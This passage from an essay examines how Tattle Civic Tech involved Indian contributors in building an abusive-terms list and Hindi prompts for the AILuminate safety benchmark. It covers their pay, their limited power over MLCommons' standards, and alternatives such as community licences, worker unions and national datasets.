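A list of abusive terms came out of the same work. Filters for toxic language rely on such lists, and hardly any existed for Indian languages. By 2024 Tattle's list had more than 650 entries in four languages. Each entry recorded how severe the term was, whether people used it casually, and what kind of abuse it expressed. The Mozilla Foundation describes two years of online sessions in which researchers, activists and feminist organisations annotated the terms. In the sessions Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed, eight to ten people from four feminist media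 organisations met for an hour a week to work in a shared spreadsheet.

The contributors pointed out that some gendered insults also demean sex work as an occupation. They suggested adding "profession" to the existing categories, such as caste, religion and sexual identity. Most of the Venezuelan platform workers had no way to make such a suggestion.

### Six workshops for a Hindi benchmark

Tattle's other project was for AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 hazard categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which has 24,000 English prompts, half in a practice set and half in a hidden set for official grading. Each test is one prompt and one answer. A group of automatic judges decides whether the answer breaks MLCommons' written standard, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to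 Excellent.

Three main suppliers wrote these prompts. MLCommons let them produce Hindi, French and Chinese versions with a mix of machine translation and human revision. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* acknowledges that this method had limitations and that the suppliers had only a lay understanding of Indian culture. In mid-2024 MLCommons invited proposals for pilot projects. It received more than 20 and chose Tattle to write 2,000 Hindi prompts.

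Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how Tattle first invited people who belonged to, worked with or campaigned for groups that often face abuse. Those invited included journalists, social workers, fact-checkers and psychologists, and most had worked with Tattle before. Tattle counts 24 contributors, while Chandhiramowuli and colleagues count 23.

Tattle chose hate as one of the two hazards because it had experience with the topic. The contributors voted on the other from a list of five, and most preferred sex-related crimes.

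They then met for six online workshops of up to 90 minutes between 18 September and 15 October 2024. The first began with an introduction to language models and safety benchmarks. In later sessions, groups of six to eight people discussed a subject in Hindi and wrote prompts in a shared document, with help from a member of Tattle's team. People who joined by phone could send their prompts over WhatsApp. Some contributors mostly talked, and others turned what they said into prompts. These conversations brought out knowledge that a writing task alone might have missed. For example, contributors mentioned regional forms of caste-based sexual violence only after long discussion.

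Finally, a translator put all the prompts into standard Hindi script. Tattle's staff checked that each one matched its hazard and recorded the group or crime it concerned.

The project produced 2,014 prompts. Contributors wrote 852 of them (42%) in full, and staff made another 642 from stereotypes and templates that contributors had supplied. About 100 involved a language model. Contributors had a large influence on the subjects, but they did not review the prompts, because Tattle lacked the time and money.

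### Pay and counselling

Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money at the end. This added 932 rupees per workshop and raised the rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour.

Tattle paid contributors for their time, so unlike most platform workers, they lost no pay when they stopped to discuss a difficult case. For an earlier project to label about 8,000 tweets, Tattle had paid people by the task so that they could work at their own pace. The contributors Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed had no strong preference between the two methods.

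Most participants were satisfied with the pay. One, an assistant professor, called it an extra, "like a gift or a prize". But a past contributor turned down the benchmark project because the pay was too low. Even at ten times the usual rate, the people most willing to take part may be those who don't depend on the income.

Tattle also tried to limit the distress of working with abusive material. Contributors could open the documents only during workshops, and a mental health organisation offered them counselling, which some used. They still found the work draining, especially the three workshops on sex-related crimes. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues write that Tattle held workshops no more than once a week, but according to Tattle's report those three took place within twelve days.

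### What the contributors could change

MLCommons supplied a definition of sex-related crimes that was mainly a list of offences, such as assault, harassment and trafficking. Applying it in India raised the question of whose law to use. Marital rape, for example, is not an offence under Indian law, so a strict legal reading would have excluded it. The contributors wanted to consider violence and power instead of legal definitions, and argued that the hazard should be sexual violence rather than sex-related crimes. Tattle told them to include any act that they believed was, or should be, a crime in India.

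They also objected to a rule that purely factual answers are safe. Indian law forbids identifying the victim of a sex crime, but many people have searched online for victims' names after notorious cases. Tattle therefore added prompts that ask for facts.

MLCommons' published standard did not change in the same way. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it kept the name "sex-related crimes" and still accepts answers that only give information about such crimes. A chatbot that named a victim might therefore pass, unless the judges decided that the answer broke another rule, such as the one on privacy. The contributors could add a question to the test but not decide which answers to it were wrong.

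The standard's rule on hate differs from Tattle's list of abusive terms in a similar way. The rule allows a chatbot to demean people because of their profession, the category that contributors had suggested for the list. The standard does forbid attacks on women, and insults aimed at sex workers often attack women too, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A rule that protected every profession might also ban harmless jokes about lawyers. But Tattle could accept the contributors' suggestion because it controlled its own list, while the benchmark's standard belonged to MLCommons.

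This doesn't mean that MLCommons considered and rejected the contributors' views. It released the benchmark in late 2024, soon after the workshops, which left little time for changes. It also wanted one minimum standard for every country, which it couldn't keep if each group of contributors could rewrite it.

The framework left out some problems. For example, contributors noticed that when a prompt concerned self-harm or domestic violence, a language model recommended services in other countries. Such an answer isn't unsafe under the rules, but it doesn't help someone in India.

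### Money, licences and credit

MLCommons funded Tattle's proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle learned that its approach looked expensive. Tattle thought it was unlikely to win funding for larger datasets at that cost. MLCommons scored its main suppliers on five criteria, including price, methods and previous work. The founder of a data work firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies quote very low rates to win contracts. An organisation that wants to pay well can therefore lose contracts to firms that pay less.

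Tattle wanted contributors to help decide what happened to its datasets once they were built. The decisions included whether social media companies should get the list of abusive terms free and, if they paid, whether contributors should receive royalties. Most of those interviewed thought such decisions were outside their expertise and left them to Tattle. Those who gave an opinion mostly wanted platforms to use the data, even without paying, because it might protect people. One contributor disagreed and pressed for more independence from the industry.

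Many contributors also had more urgent concerns than online safety. Tattle's research lead recalled that some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and that one of them had asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. People in that position may be glad to share what they know in a few workshops but not want to spend more time on licensing.

Unlike the workers who checked ImageNet's pictures, the contributors received public credit. Tattle's report lists them by name, most with a short biography. Ghosh and colleagues thank Tattle's staff by name and refer readers to the report for the contributors' names.

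### Do the prompts test models better?

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied how Tattle worked, but did not test whether its prompts evaluate models better than other prompts. Tattle's staff looked at a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. They found that several of the hate prompts concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets in India, and that the language was too formal. The prompts about sex-related crimes were more relevant but left out many Indian practices and settings. Tattle had an interest in finding faults, though any Hindi speaker could check these.

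More realistic prompts don't necessarily reveal more failures, and studies that compared local prompts with translated ones have reached different results. Ghosh and colleagues mention a separate report that compares Tattle's prompts with the main suppliers' Hindi prompts. To settle the question, researchers would need to run both sets on the same models, have Hindi speakers judge the answers, and count the failures that only one of the sets exposed. They should also group similar prompts, because at least 776 of Tattle's 2,014 came from templates.

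A newer project, *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026), did test models. The researchers worked with civil society organisations from Jordan, Francophone West Africa and Kenya to collect 3,022 examples relating to online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Existing detection models had poor recall on this data, missing much of the abuse, but improved after further training on it.

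This is good evidence that existing models have a gap that local data can help close, but weaker evidence that participation itself helped. Models usually do better on a test after training on similar examples, and ordinary paid annotators who spoke the languages might have produced equally useful data. A comparison with such annotators would show what the organisations' involvement added.

### What other remedies redistribute

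Workshops are only one way to deal with unequal control over data. The alternatives give people different things:

| Remedy | What it gives people | What it leaves unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshops like Tattle's | Better pay and influence over content | The funder's budget and scoring rules |
| Records of who decided what | Information | The right to decide |
| Community licences | Control over later use | Who can afford to build datasets |
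| Worker organisation | Bargaining power | The authority of requesters that refuse to bargain |
| National safety datasets | Authority for institutions in the country | Inequalities within the country |

**Documentation** is probably the easiest to introduce. Templates such as Datasheets for Datasets already cover what a dataset contains, including whether it divides people into groups. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to record how annotators matched items to categories and who had the power to decide. For the faces project in Sofia, this would show that the annotators had no part in choosing the ethnicities.

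Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020), in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, propose that researchers who work with language data ask who or what their research includes, who or what it excludes, how it defines knowledge, and who has or could gain agency. They want researchers to answer these questions with the people concerned. Where that is impossible, they recommend a "data biography" that records who collected the data, when, how and why they collected it, where they stored it, and who owns it.

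Such records can show when a claim about participation is overstated. Because Tattle published how it produced its prompts, readers can work out that contributors wrote 42% of them. But Miceli and colleagues point out that requesters often treat this information as a trade secret, and that documentation takes time and money. Workers who could lose their jobs or accounts also have good reason not to write down their objections.

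**Community licences** apply after a dataset exists. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite the Kaitiakitanga License (named after the Māori word for guardianship), the Esethu License and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. Communities developed these for language datasets to discourage companies from taking data without giving anything back. Older open licences such as Creative Commons made reuse easy but did not stop companies from training private models on shared material.

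A community can license only the data it owns. MLCommons required its main suppliers to give it ownership of their prompts, so a community that accepted those terms could not set its own conditions later. Licenses are also hard to enforce, because outsiders seldom know what data a company has trained on, and lawsuits are expensive. In Tattle's case, restrictive terms might have gone against the wishes of contributors who wanted platforms to use the data as widely as possible.

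**Worker organisation** suits people who do data work for a living better than it suits Tattle's contributors, who met for a month and mostly had other occupations. Pidoux and colleagues describe a joint research project between ACMU, a union of African content moderators, and the organisation PersonalData.IO, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025. The two agreed how to divide the external funding, jointly wrote the consent form and data management plan, and discussed the results at weekly meetings. The union therefore had some control over the money and the questions, which interviewees rarely have.

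A union could also negotiate protection for workers who question an instruction, which would address their fear of being banned more directly than a workshop does. The union would need a company willing to negotiate, and Fairwork found none among the platforms it rated.

**National datasets** can move authority from foreign laboratories to domestic institutions. AnswerCarefully, for example, is a Japanese collection of risky questions with safe answers. Imamura, Ideuchi and Fujita (2026), in *A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation*, checked 316 of its questions about illegal activities against Japanese law. They found a relevant law for 269 (85%), judged that 37 did not involve anything illegal, and left ten undecided. Only one question concerned theft, the most common offence under Japan's Penal Code, and none concerned traffic offences.

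Imamura and colleagues propose writing new questions directly from statutes and naming the relevant law in each entry. They began with the Minor Offenses Act, under which even dressing up as a police officer can be illegal. Naming the law makes labels much easier to check, since anyone who doubts that an act is illegal can look it up.

But this approach lets lawmakers define harm, so a dataset can suit a country's legal system and still omit harms that matter to people who live there. In India, it would have excluded marital rape, which Tattle included. The Japanese researchers set aside disinformation and unethical advice because the rules that define them are less clear.

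### Does participation only lend legitimacy?

Critics worry that organisations can gain credibility by inviting people to take part, without giving up any control. *Power to the People?* (2022) acknowledges that one set of participatory exercises for documenting datasets can encourage reflection and build trust, and that the exercises make the result seem more legitimate. But the organisers mainly want better datasets, so participants get fixed roles and clearly defined tasks.

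Chandhiramowuli and colleagues give a harsher example, Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which asks outside organisations to help protect vulnerable users. Some of these partners reviewed the programme and found that it lacked resources. They carried much of the burden and risk of reporting problems, while Meta made no commitment to fix the problems they reported.

The criticism partly applies to the Hindi benchmark. Someone who hears that social workers and activists helped write the prompts may wrongly assume that they also approved the scoring rules. Tattle was open about this in its report, where it criticises MLCommons' framework and explains who did what.

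Several contributors answered the criticism. One said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", because the platforms would not act on their own. A filter built with Tattle's list could still spare some people abuse, even if the company that built the filter contributed nothing and took the credit.

People may also have good reasons not to want control. Most contributors were content to leave licensing to Tattle, and their declining an extra responsibility is a poor reason to call the project a failure. This argument is weaker for the definitions of harm, because contributors had strong views about them and MLCommons kept the final say.

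Participation can also have benefits unrelated to control. *Reimagining Data Work* describes workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news stories about gender-related violence in several languages. The workshops encouraged dialogue and helped build a community among people working on similar problems, benefits that might last even if nobody used the dataset.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that including people in a dataset may prevent some future harm but does not repair the harm already done to them. Repair would require giving those people the power to hold AI companies to account. No dataset project can achieve that alone, so this more demanding test is more useful for judging companies and regulators than for choosing between ways of writing prompts. For that choice, it makes more sense to ask whether contributors could change a decision that the funder cared about.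 There is no evidence that Tattle's contributors changed the standard, although they did change the prompts.

### Local depth, cost and comparability

The contributors' pay was probably not the main obstacle to a larger project. Even if 24 people had attended all six workshops at the final rate, their fees would have come to about 393,000 rupees ($4,400), or $2.20 per prompt. At $2.20 per prompt, fees for a Hindi set as large as the 24,000 English prompts would be about $53,000, plus the cost of staff, translation and counselling.

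Organising the work would be harder. Tattle needed six workshops to produce 2,000 prompts, so at that rate 24,000 would take 72, and each new language would need its own workshops. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) considers which Indian languages future safety benchmarks should add. The method also suits some hazards better than others. A social worker in Delhi knows things about local hatred that a supplier abroad does not, but neither is likely to know much about chemical weapons.

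An open contest can produce data much faster. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes one in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks in African languages and mixtures of languages. The organisers checked the submissions and kept 4,216, about twice as many entries as Tattle's dataset contains. The participants may well have known the languages just as intimately. But a contest leaves little room to discuss what counts as harm, and it probably appeals more to people who enjoy technical challenges than to people who support victims of violence.

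Local prompts also make it harder to compare results across countries. Mustafa and Wu, who reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, found that safety tests often miss culturally specific harm. A test that captures it will differ from one country to the next. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 60 of 1,000 English prompts and 120 of 1,000 Hindi ones. If Indian contributors wrote the Hindi prompts themselves, the gap could mean that the chatbot is less safe in Hindi or that the Hindi prompts are harder.

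AILuminate partly solves this by grading chatbots against reference models. If the reference models also fail twice as often on the Hindi set, the chatbot can get the same grade in both languages. But the equal grades could hide that people in India get more harmful answers. Publishing the failure rates next to the grades would help, as would scoring a shared set of translated prompts separately from the local ones.

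MLCommons has since moved some authority over scoring to other countries. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark in which regional partners decide what counts as an acceptable answer, within a shared framework. By March 2026 the benchmark had more than 7,000 prompts combining text and images from four places. One prompt is about giving a clock to a retiring Chinese colleague. A good answer would mention that the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one associated with funerals, which a general list of hazards would not include.

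These partners have a power that Tattle's contributors lacked, but most are large institutions. They include a foundation in Singapore, universities in India and South Korea, and Microsoft and Google, which make AI models themselves. People within a country also disagree about harm. Tattle's contributors differed from Indian law on marital rape, and a partner that defines acceptable answers for India would have to choose between the two positions.
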